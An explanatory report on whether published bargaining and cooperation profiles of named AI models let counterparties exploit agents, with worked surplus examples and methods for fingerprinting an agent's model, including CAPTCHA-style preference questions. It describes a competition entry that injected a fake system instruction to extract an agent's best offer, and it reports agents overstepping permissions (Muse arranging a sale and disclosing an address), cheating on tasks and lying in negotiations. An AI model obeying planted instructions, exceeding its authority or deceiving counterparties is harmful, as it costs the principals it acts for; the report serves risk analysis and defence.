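# Security risks of publishing strategic profiles of deployed AI models

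## What a strategic profile is and how it could be used against an agent

A strategic profile is a published description of how a named AI model tends to act when its result depends on what others do, such as when it bargains, bids, cooperates or trades. Academic groups, AI companies and independent evaluators produce these profiles, often as leaderboards, to learn what models can do and to help firms choose among them. The same models also act for people and companies in real transactions. A seller who knows which model is acting for the buyer, and has read its profile, may get a better price than a seller who has not. Whether publishing profiles is a security risk depends on how large this advantage is, under what conditions it arises, and how much of it comes from the publication itself.

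### Models, agents and the people behind them

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot buy anything by itself. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use. The agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this until it finishes the task or needs a human.

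The harness is the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions, such as sending a message or filling in an order form. The deployer is the firm that configures the model as an agent, runs it, and writes its instructions, such as to be polite, never pay more than 80, and ask before paying. The principal is the person or firm the agent acts for, and whose money is at stake. A company that automates its own purchasing is both deployer and principal. When a consumer uses an agent run by a technology company, the consumer is the principal and the company is the deployer.

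Anthropic's policy paper counts the instructions as part of the harness, while its engineering guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses the word for the software alone. Separating the instructions from the software helps here because evaluators usually publish results under the model's name, even though, as Anthropic notes in the guide, anyone who tests "an agent" tests the harness and model together. The same model may bargain differently with other instructions, or if a manager has to approve each deal.

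### Agents that already buy, sell and trade

Large companies use agents to negotiate with suppliers. Liang and Xu (2026) report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart has deployed agents from the vendor Pactum across thousands of suppliers, to handle the many small contracts that buyers rarely have time to negotiate. Other vendors manage procurement negotiations for Boeing and BP. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) also lists the shipping company Maersk and the telecom company Vodafone. At Maersk, a human expert still approves the final agreement, according to MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*.

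Consumers got comparable tools in 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a personal agent that can fill in forms, buy things and negotiate. Its suggested uses include selling a car and lowering a bill. Muse is supposed to check with its user before a purchase. Within days of the launch, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) described a man whose Muse had negotiated a Facebook Marketplace sale, agreed a price, given out his address and arranged a pickup before he realised that anyone was coming. It was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used ones he had already granted, and Meta was investigating.

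Retailers are setting terms for the agents that visit them. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) reported in October that Walmart customers would soon be able to either approve each order themselves or give the agent a spending limit of up to $200. It also reported that Home Depot would admit agents that disclose who they are and which customer they serve.

Agents are already used on a large scale in finance. The brokerage Robinhood opened trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers at the end of September (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). In a demonstration, the user picked the model by name from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. By then, agents of various kinds, including ones that customers had connected themselves, were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform.

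A profile of how a model haggles matters in procurement, second-hand markets and anywhere else two sides negotiate terms. Most online purchases still have a fixed price, as Practical Ecommerce points out, so the profile is useless at an ordinary checkout.

### One bargain, worked through

A negotiator's reservation value is the worst terms they would accept rather than walk away. If an item cost the seller 40 and is worth 80 to the buyer, those are their reservation values. Agents sometimes accept worse terms. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an experiment in which a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and the agent agreed to $900. In Liang and Xu's simulated supply negotiations, the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of cases, and the strongest tier never did.

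A party's surplus is what it gains from a deal compared with having no deal. At a price p the seller gains p − 40 and the buyer gains 80 − p, so they always divide a total surplus of 40. A price of 60 gives each side 20.

Now suppose the buyer delegates to an agent that accepts any price up to 72 after some haggling. The seller's best response, meaning the strategy that earns the most against this opponent, is to ask for 72 and wait. The seller takes 32 of the 40 and the buyer keeps 8.

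Judging how badly the agent has done requires a benchmark, usually a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. This is a loose benchmark for haggling. If each side names one price and they trade only when the prices match, every price from 40 to 80 is an equilibrium. That includes 72, because paying 72 is better than walking away if the seller will truly accept nothing less.

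Rules about who speaks when narrow the range. In the alternating-offers model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, the parties take turns to propose, and each round of delay multiplies the remaining surplus by a factor δ slightly below 1. A threat counts only if the party would carry it out when the moment came. Call the proposer's equilibrium share x. The other side could refuse, become the proposer and keep x of a surplus that has shrunk to δ of its size, so the proposer must offer it exactly that much: 1 − x = δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.9, a seller who proposes first gets about 21 of the 40. As delay becomes cheaper the figure approaches 20, which is the price of 60. (Liang and Xu study a harder game, in which the seller does not know how much demand the buyer faces, and use a version of equilibrium that also tracks what each side believes.)

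With 60 as the benchmark, the agent's exploitability is 12, which is the 32 that an opponent earns with a best response minus the 20 it would earn under equilibrium play. An agent that held out for 60 would have an exploitability of zero.

The buyer in this example has paid 72 for something worth 80 and may be content. Some evidence suggests that people in this position do not notice the loss. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, and the company secretly varied which model represented whom. The same broken folding bike, traded between the same two people, sold for $65 when the larger model, Opus 4.5, represented the seller and $38 when the smaller Haiku 4.5 did. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was even. The experiment is weak evidence about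 deliberate exploitation, because nobody was using a profile and the volunteers were colleagues trading small items.

### Honest pressure, lies and planted instructions

One way for a seller to pursue those extra 12 units is to ask for 72, turn down lower bids and keep quiet about the cost. This is hard but honest bargaining. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, sets a similar standard by stating that Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation, without representing that party's interests.

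Another way is to claim falsely that a rival buyer has offered 75, which is deception. A seller whose cost is 40 is also, strictly, being deceptive when they say "72 is the lowest I can go", though many hagglers expect that lie and discount it.

Prompt injection gives the agent instructions instead of trying to persuade it of anything about the deal. The attacker hides them in material that the agent has to process, hoping the model will treat them as a command from someone it should obey. In a competition described by MIT Sloan, with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, an entry called "Inject+Voss" sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from opening to best and final. It also assured them that it would not see the answers, which was a lie, so the categories can overlap. The entry performed very well. A seller who can extract the best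 and final offer this way does not need to estimate where the agent tends to close.

Using pressure alone worked less well in the same competition. An entry called "The Art of the Deal", which was instructed to win by ruthless tactics, struggled to claim value because other agents routinely walked away from it.

A profile can help with all of these approaches. An honest haggler benefits from knowing that a model usually gives in by the fourth round, a liar from knowing that it accepts unverified claims about rival bidders, and an injector from knowing which style of fake notice it follows. Each approach requires a different defence. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists malicious instructions hidden in a website among the ways an assistant can end up pursuing the wrong objective, and developers train models to resist them, though imperfectly. A deployer can make an agent check claims about rival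 offers. If the seller just waits for the agent to give in, the buyer needs an agent that bargains better or has a firmer limit.

### Ranking, tendency, exploit recipe

Published detail comes in grades, which an invented model called Heron can illustrate.

A ranking orders models by how well they do, such as placing Heron seventh of nine models as a buyer. A seller can learn from this that Heron may be a soft opponent, but not how to act on that.

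A tendency is a statement of how the model usually acts, such as "As a buyer, Heron concedes in every round and usually closes in the fourth, keeping about a fifth of the surplus." This is the agent that closes at 72. The seller now has a reason to be patient, but a real seller does not know that the buyer's value is 80 and cannot compute 72 without a decent guess at it. Liang and Xu's finding that models from different providers keep different shares of the surplus belongs to this grade.

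An exploit recipe lists moves that reliably make the model lose: "Open at twice the expected price, refuse two bids without comment, then give a final price with a ten-minute deadline. Heron accepted in 19 of 20 trials." Someone with no bargaining skill could follow it, and so could a script that talks to thousands of agents at once. This grade overlaps with the previous one, since a competent reader can often work out a recipe from a sufficiently detailed description of a tendency.

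### What has to hold for a profile to do harm

For a publication to cost a principal money, four things must be true together:

1. The profile describes the deployed agent correctly.
2. The adversary identifies the model behind the agent.
3. The adversary can turn the tendency into gain.
4. The adversary could not have learned the tendency as cheaply alone.

The accuracy condition is less certain to hold than a leaderboard suggests. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off that surround commercial procurement agents, to see how the bare models bargain. They also found that the degree of patience written into the prompt explained 90% of the variation in surplus division that their design produced. In Project Deal, by contrast, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers'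 higher asking prices. These results are compatible, because Liang and Xu changed a number in a game where both agents had the payoff formulas, while the employees in Project Deal mostly asked for a style of bargaining. How well a profile fits a deployed agent probably depends on which instructions the deployer has changed.

Identification may take skill, or none at all where a company advertises the model, as Meta does with the Muse Spark model behind Muse.

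How much an adversary can gain depends at least as much on the deployment as on the model. A spending cap of 65 rules out a price of 72, whatever the agent's habits. Errors also reduce the adversary's gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the profile fits the deployed agent 70% of the time and that the seller identifies the model correctly 80% of the time. If these are independent, both are right in 56% of deals. If the buyer's agent accepts 72 in those deals and walks away from the rest, the seller earns 0.56 × 32 on average, about 18, which is less than the 20 from just proposing 60. Demanding 72 is more profitable only if both are right in more than 62.5% of deals. But if the agent keeps negotiating after refusing, and the seller can fall back to 60, a wrong guess causes only a short delay, and the attempt is worth making at much lower odds.

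The last condition concerns uplift, which is how much a publication adds to an attacker's expected gain beyond what the attacker could have achieved without it. A seller might discover the 72 within a single conversation by starting high and coming down slowly, or might rent the same model and rehearse against it. If the rehearsal costs 500 and each deal then yields an extra 12, it pays for itself after 42 deals. A firm that sells to thousands of agents would rehearse anyway, so a free profile would save it only the 500. Someone with one bike to sell would never do so, and would therefore have the knowledge only if the profile were published.

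## What public profiles say about named models

How well a profile describes a deployed agent depends first on how the evaluator produced it. Evaluators usually set up a game with known payoffs, have a model play one of the roles many times, and record its moves and results. They also have to choose an opponent, and that choice limits what a reader can conclude.

Self-play needs only one model, which takes both roles, but the results are ambiguous. If the buyer ends up with 90% of the surplus, the model may be a strong buyer or a weak seller. Pairing different models helps to distinguish these possibilities. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes a full round-robin, in which every model faces every other as both buyer and seller, partly to see which models draw their opponents into deals that are worse than walking away. An evaluator can also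 write a program to play the other side. Because the evaluator knows the program's limits and rules exactly, it is easier to trace a bad result to something the model did.

### Who gets the larger share

Liang and Xu have published some of the most detailed bargaining profiles. In their game, a seller makes a product for 30 a unit and a buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40. For up to ten rounds, the two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and both earn nothing if they fail to agree. Each agent knows the payoff formulas and how patient both sides are (the discount factor δ).

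Nine models played 9,840 of these negotiations: an older baseline model, a mid-tier model and a flagship from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models). In the benchmark, a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, players track beliefs and would settle after 1.25 rounds on average. The models took 2.98 rounds, though they agreed 98.9% of the time and secured 95.4% of the available surplus, before counting any cost of delay.

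In self-play, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Qwen's. Qwen's results ranged from 53% for the smallest model to 91% for the flagship, Qwen3-Max. The cross-play results suggest that Qwen3-Max's high figure mainly reflects weak selling rather than strong buying. It got 61% of the surplus when it bought from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but only 21% when it sold to Gemini. Gemini's self-play result was close to even, yet it did best in mixed pairs, averaging 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller.

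Within each pair of flagships, swapping which model sold changed the buyer's share of the surplus by 7 to 18 percentage points. On a surplus of 40, as in the example of the agent that pays 72, 18 points would be worth about 7. The models' bargaining styles in the transcripts may partly explain the difference. Gemini typically opened by claiming between 82% and 92% of the surplus, while Qwen3-Max as a seller tended to make passive counter-offers of its cost plus a margin. A buyer who knows this has a reason to open very low against Qwen3-Max.

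The contracts that lost money for one side came almost entirely from older models. The mid-tier models accepted them in 0.6% of negotiations and the baseline tier in 19.2%. Rates varied widely within the baseline tier, although all its models had been instructed to reject such contracts. GPT-4o-mini accepted them in 36.2% of cases, Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only baseline model that reasons before it answers, in 2.9%. Most of the errors came from buyers who overestimated their revenue. A seller facing such a buyer can take more than the whole surplus, but the deployer can easily prevent this by having ordinary software recalculate the profit before the agent signs.

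*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models in 1,800 price negotiations each against a programmed opponent. Twelve of the models closed at least 95% of possible deals, so the share of the surplus they captured distinguishes them better than the deal rate does. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro closed the most deals, at 99.9%, but captured only 52% of the surplus, compared with 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini captured 19%, less than a simple program that conceded 1% of the remaining distance to its limit in every round.

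The benchmark also measures whether a model walks away when no deal is possible, how accurately it infers the opponent's limit, urgency and stance, and whether it follows the rules. The finding most useful to an adversary is that all thirteen models earned less when the opponent's messages gave real hints about its stance than when they revealed little, even though the hints should have helped. The difference ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points of the surplus, and for four of the models it could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think that the models concede too much to a warm opponent and handle a pushy one badly. The loss is small, but an adversary can easily change its tone.

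In Project Deal, Anthropic ran four copies of its office marketplace. Opus 4.5 represented everybody in two of them, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus runs led to people actually exchanging goods, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Among items that sold at least twice across the four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12, although part of Opus's advantage may come from picking better opportunities rather than haggling better.

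Users' rankings of their results, like their fairness ratings, barely reflected this difference. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. If that holds outside Anthropic's office, deployers can't rely on customer complaints to discover that counterparties are exploiting an agent.

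### Cooperation, promises and lies

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games. The models behaved similarly in auctions and other competitive games, but in cooperation games such as the prisoner's dilemma, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

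In the basic version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. The models knew that they would play ten rounds, and Affonso found three patterns in how they approached the end:

- Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in almost every first round and still did so in about 57% of last rounds.
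- Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and in more than half of all rounds up to the ninth, then never in the tenth.
- GPT-5 Nano cooperated in fewer than 3% of rounds from start to finish.

A selfish opponent would defect in the last round anyway, because that earns more whatever the other side does. The profile helps it decide whether to start earlier. Against Gemini 3 Pro, it should defect in round nine, because Gemini can only retaliate in round ten, when it defects regardless. Against Opus 4.6, it should wait until round ten, because defecting in round nine gains at most 2 points and Opus cooperates only 4.5% of the time after a defection. The opponent's expected score for defecting in round ten would therefore fall from about 3.3 points (0.57 × 5 + 0.43 × 1) to about 1.2, a loss of 2.1. The true loss is probably larger, because Opus's 57% cooperation rate in round ten is an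 average that includes games in which the opponent had already defected.

This reasoning works only when the players know which round is last, as in a supply contract with an end date. In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had six models play a similar game in which each round might be the last, so there is no obvious round in which to use the trick. They scored each model by its average payoff against the others.

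Affonso's results for the strongest models are also limited. The nine frontier models, including Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, and only once for each combination of game and strategy. Cooperation in these games also does not predict a softer stance in negotiation. Models with high cooperation rates did not demand less in Affonso's bargaining games, and Opus 4.6, the most cooperative of the 25, took the largest share of the surplus in Zhang and colleagues' test.

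*When Agents Lie* (2026), by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, gives a different profile of Opus 4.6. They had each agent in a group of five plan privately, announce what it would do, and then act. Groups made up entirely of Opus 4.6 agents kept all their announcements in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort any agent made, but broke 61.9% of them in a game where one agent had to bear a cost for the group. GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements ranged from 15.3% to 96.7% across the six games.

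A model can break a promise in a way that benefits the other players. Agents running Llama 4 Maverick announced that they would order an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one, which left everyone splitting the bill better off. A model's promise-breaking rate is therefore of little use to an adversary who doesn't also know which game it was measured in and who gained.

Lying in negotiations seems to vary with the situation too. For *PieArena* (2026), Zhu, Cui and colleagues adapted cases from a business-school negotiation course, such as a property sale and a job offer with several terms. They scored the deals and checked the transcripts for lies, arithmetic errors, agreements worse than walking away, and badly formatted contracts. Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40%, GPT-5.2 about 34% and Grok 4 about 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23% when the parties had several terms to trade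 off and 50% when they haggled over a single price. The profiles also show that GPT-4.1 calculated correctly only 5.4% of the time, so a counterparty might try hiding a bad offer in complicated terms.

The most current public record covers models' conduct more than their bargaining. Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), one benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

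These cheating rates are weak evidence of how a model negotiates. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also lists prompt injection among the tracker's benchmarks. That benchmark matters more to a dishonest counterparty, because a ranking on it would show which models to try attacking first. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, which also denies attackers a set of worked examples.

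### Rankings, tendencies and recipes

Public profiles vary in detail and in the age of the models they cover. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house, with a seller's minimum of $225,000 and a buyer's maximum of $235,000. Sellers running GPT-4.1 mini often revealed their minimum early, against instructions, and the median deal closed at exactly that price.

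| Publication | Newest models covered | Detail most useful to a counterparty | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Project Deal) | Opus 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Haiku gets worse prices than Opus | Ranking |
| Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | Scores for each model, without the test items | Ranking |
| Yue and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini | Average payoff against other models | Mostly ranking |
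| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Opus 4.5 | Rates of lying and miscalculation | Ranking and tendency |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 | Which announcements a model keeps, game by game | Tendency |
| Liang and Xu | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | Who gives way to whom, and in which role | Tendency |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 | Typical offers round by round, and results against six types of opponent | Detailed tendency |
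| Affonso | GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | When cooperation stops, and the response to a defection | Tendency, close to a recipe |
| Shah and colleagues | o4-mini, GPT-4.1 mini | Sellers reveal their minimum | Tendency, close to a recipe |

None of these publications fully explains how to exploit a model in a realistic sale. The closest they come is reporting findings simple enough for a reader to turn directly into moves, such as Affonso's endgame results. Another such finding is that Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 14% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 22% after its opponent had defected, so the best strategy against it is to defect every time.

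A publication can also offer more than the grade of its results table suggests. The public *TERMS-Bench* site shows how each model does against each type of opponent, and includes the models' prompt and three complete negotiations. It also explains the programmed opponent's rules, such as how the opponent exploits a model that concedes quickly. A reader still has to work out which moves beat a particular model, for example by optimising an attack against it, but these details are a good starting point.

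### What changes when the deployment changes

A profile describes a model under one set of instructions, in one harness, with one kind of opponent. Changing the instructions alone can make a large difference. In Liang and Xu's results, four factors (prompted patience, model tier, the buyer's level of demand and who proposes first) together explain only about 15% of the variation between deals. They attribute 90% of that explained variation, or about 14 percentage points, to patience. The provider is not one of the four factors, so the 90% figure doesn't show whether instructions matter more than the choice of provider.

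In negotiations between flagship models, buyers got 81% of the surplus when the prompts made the buyer much more patient than the seller, and 46% when the prompts made the seller much more patient. That gap of about 35 points is roughly twice the largest effect of changing which model was the seller. A deployer could therefore make a profile much less useful to a counterparty by changing one number in the prompt.

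However, few deployers have a discount factor to change. Liang and Xu note that commercial systems instead give agents contract terms, permitted ranges and fallback rules. When the two removed discounting from their prompts, negotiations lasted longer, but Qwen buyers still got the largest share and OpenAI buyers the smallest. The differences between providers therefore do not seem to depend on the discounting instruction.

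The general pattern across providers also held when Liang and Xu repeated the self-play negotiations with numbers only. Five of the nine models showed no detectable change in how they divided the surplus. Among the others, the buyer's share in GPT-5 mini's self-play rose from 42% to 51%, while the two newer Gemini models shifted toward the seller. For some models, a profile based on free conversation may therefore be misleading about an agent that fills in a bidding form.

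Background information can matter even more. Shah and colleagues tried six versions of the house sale, varying each side's alternatives and time pressure. GPT-4.1 mini's median price was $225,000 in all six when the prompt left out the details of the house and its neighbours, and between $230,000 and $233,800 when it included them. A few paragraphs of context therefore moved at least half of the $10,000 total surplus from the buyer to the seller. A real deployer would almost certainly supply such details.

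A harness, the software built around a model, changes some models' results far more than others'. Zhu and colleagues compared bare models with versions in a harness that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round. When Claude Opus 4.5 negotiated a job with itself, it realised 80% of the possible joint gains without the harness and 90% with it. Only the bare version did significantly worse than business-school students. GPT-5 realised 96% without the harness, and adding it made little difference. The harness can also make results worse. In negotiations over several terms, Claude Sonnet 4.5's calculations were correct 80% of the time without it and 57% with it. A bare model's low rank is therefore weak evidence about a company's product built on that model.

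It is also hard to predict a model's behavior under a deployer's own rules from its published conduct score, because models respond differently to the same instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises with and without orders not to cheat. The strictest orders cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% but increased it in four models. These were cybersecurity tasks, so the figures do not transfer to commerce.

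Bargaining style was more stable across changes in the opponent or the goods. Zhang and colleagues sorted models into five styles, such as anchoring high and holding firm, or anchoring high and then conceding. Each model kept the same style against all six types of opponent. When they replaced invented prices with price histories for 831 Amazon products, the models' ranking stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means an identical ranking). The penalty for responding to the opponent's tone shrank for every model in that version, perhaps because the models could anchor on the product's market price.

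A counterparty can put some trust in the order of the models and in their general style, but much less in the exact figures. A seller who knows that a model concedes steadily has a reason to wait, but can't use a chart to find the price at which a particular company's agent will close the deal. A model's profile as a seller may also be no guide to its behavior as a buyer, as was the case with Qwen3-Max.

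### When a new version replaces the model

A model's profile can change greatly between versions. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% in version 2.0 to 56.8% in version 3. A counterparty that predicted either company's newer model from its older one would have been badly wrong. Claude's larger models were steadier, with four versions between 69.0% and 71.5%.

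Bargaining results seem to change less between neighbouring versions. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the share of the surplus rose from 53% for GPT-5.4 to 61% for GPT-5.5, and fell slightly from 69% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 66% for Opus 4.7. These comparisons use the same test on consecutive models, but two pairs are limited evidence for a general pattern. Liang and Xu expect broad findings to last, such as differences between providers and the concentration of loss-making deals in weak models, but advise remeasuring the specific shares and rankings whenever providers update their systems.

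Most of the flagships in these studies now have successors. Three of the papers tested GPT-5.2, which predates the GPT-6 models, and Gemini 4 has succeeded Gemini 3 Pro. The newest versions in the bargaining papers are GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gray Swan covers GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, but on misuse and conduct rather than on how they divide a surplus. None of the bargaining papers cover the three models offered in Robinhood's trading demonstration (GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.8).

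An old profile remains useful against a deployer that has not upgraded, perhaps to save money. GPT-4o-mini is the clearest case, because several groups have tested it and found it weak. It signed loss-making contracts in over a third of Liang and Xu's negotiations, captured 19% of the surplus against Zhang and colleagues' programmed opponent, and typically settled for its minimum as a seller in the house sale.

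## How a counterparty identifies the model behind an agent

A seller can use a profile only after working out which model the buyer's agent runs on. Some companies advertise the model. When they don't, asking the agent is unreliable. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models ten times each which model they were, and only 8% of the replies gave the exact model. All ten replies from DeepSeek-V4-Flash named GPT-4o mini.

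Fingerprinting means inferring the model from its behaviour. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from watermarking, where someone deliberately plants a signal in a model or its output. Fingerprinting uses traits the model already has, so it requires nobody's cooperation. Some methods need the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, while others need only its replies to queries. A counterparty never has the weights, and it often cannot send arbitrary queries either, because the agent is there to do business. How well it can identify the model depends on what the agent lets it see.

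### Free text and one-word answers

An early method, *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), sends an application a fixed set of questions and uses a trained classifier to recognise the model from its written replies. *Invisible Traces* (2025) explains that a good question draws replies that differ widely between models but stay much the same for any one model, however the application configures it. With eight questions, LLMmap distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy.

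Some of LLMmap's questions ask outright which model is replying, which would look odd during a sale. The method is also less accurate when other software sits between the questioner and the model. When Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran it through three coding agents in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, it identified the right model out of 24 in only 45% to 57% of cases, though this is still more than ten times the rate expected from guessing.

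A counterparty can collect free text from an agent just by negotiating with it, without asking any special questions. Sun and colleagues used a classifier that identified, with 97% accuracy, which of five models had written a chat reply (cited in Bruckner, 2026, *One Token Is Enough*). The classifier needed long replies, though, and negotiation messages tend to be short.

Bruckner's own method needs only one word per reply. It uses ten trivial requests in four languages, such as naming a random number from 1 to 100, a colour or a city. Bruckner put each request to 165 models 15 or 30 times. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. When asked for a number, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time.

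The fingerprint is the whole pattern of answers. To compare two patterns, Bruckner used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. The typical divergence was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between different models. To check a claimed identity, an observer sets a threshold between these values. At the threshold where the test rejected true claims as often as it accepted false ones, each error occurred 7.3% of the time. Guessing a model's family from its nearest neighbour was correct in 59.5% of cases, compared with 18.4% by chance.

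Even a reduced version of this test takes about 120 queries and has an error rate of 10.6%. A seller can hardly ask a buyer's agent for 120 random numbers, so the method suits a customer who pays for direct access to a model and wants to check which model it is.

### Multiple-choice questions posing as a security check

A counterparty can identify the model from far fewer answers if it chooses the questions well and gives the agent a reason to respond. Many websites make visitors pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell humans from programs, and agents now solve many of these tests to continue their tasks. CAPTA, which Yan and colleagues presented in November 2026, replaces the usual puzzle with multiple-choice questions about preferences. When Yan and colleagues asked for a colour of the rainbow 20 times, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 always chose blue, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen 3.7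 Flash always chose red.

How well a question distinguishes models depends heavily on its wording. Four models all chose the lion when asked for the most iconic symbol of Africa. When asked simply to choose an African animal, GPT-5.6 Luna picked the giraffe, Claude Sonnet 5 usually picked the elephant, Gemini 3.7 Flash usually picked the zebra, and Kimi K2.6 still picked the lion.

To find questions that separate models, Yan and colleagues had two models write candidates, which left 275 after one of the two removed duplicates. Seven models then listed possible answers to each one. The less their lists overlapped, the higher the question's diversity score:

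D = 1 − (the average, over all the listed answers, of the share of models that listed each one)

If all seven models list the same answers, every share is 1 and D is 0. If each answer comes from only one model, every share is 1/7 and D is about 0.86. The five best questions averaged a D of 0.79.

Yan and colleagues kept the top 30 questions and removed some of the answer options. Each question started with up to 30 sensible options and a few wrong ones. They gave another model data on how often each model chose each option, but not the options themselves, and it proposed which to remove. They kept a removal if it improved at least two of three measures, such as how much an answer reveals about the model's identity. Removing an option that several models favour often exposes differences between them. For example, when asked to choose a board-game token, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini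 3.7 Flash and Kimi K2.6 always chose the meeple, a small wooden figure. Without that option, they nearly always chose the knight, thimble, cone and car, respectively. When a single question was used to tell seven models apart, pruning the options raised average accuracy from 47% to 67%.

The last step of preparation is to ask every candidate model every question about 50 times and record how often it gives each answer. Yan and colleagues add one to every count, so that an answer the model never gave still gets a small probability. Without this correction, one unusual reply could rule out the right model.

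When an agent arrives, the service looks up how likely each candidate model was to give the answers it received, and multiplies those probabilities. Suppose there are three equally likely models, and the agent has answered two questions (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Probability of answer 1 | Probability of answer 2 | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 87% |
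| B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 7% |
| C | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 6% |

The products add up to 0.83, and model A's product, 0.72, is about 87% of that, so there is about an 87% chance that the agent runs model A. After the first answer alone, the chance would have been 60% (0.90 out of 1.50). The multiplication assumes that a model's answer to one question does not affect its answer to the other. The result also depends on the starting odds. If the seller knew that 80% of visiting agents ran model B, 10% ran A, and 10% ran C, the same two answers would put the chance of A at only 58%.

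Whether 87% accuracy is enough depends on how much the seller loses by guessing wrong. In the earlier example, where the buyer walks away after a wrong guess, demanding 72 was worthwhile only if the profile and the identification were both right in more than 62.5% of deals. If the profile fits 70% of the time, the seller has to identify the model correctly more than 89% of the time, so the 87% accuracy from two answers like these falls just short.

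Across 25 models, CAPTA identified the correct model 91.7% of the time with five questions and 99.0% with ten. Closely related models were the hardest to tell apart. With ten questions, CAPTA was right about Grok 4.5 in 93.4% of cases, and it mostly confused it with Grok 4.6. Also with ten questions, it was right every time about Muse Spark 1.1, which belongs to the same line as the model behind Meta's Muse agent. CAPTA needed 21 questions to reach 99% for every model.

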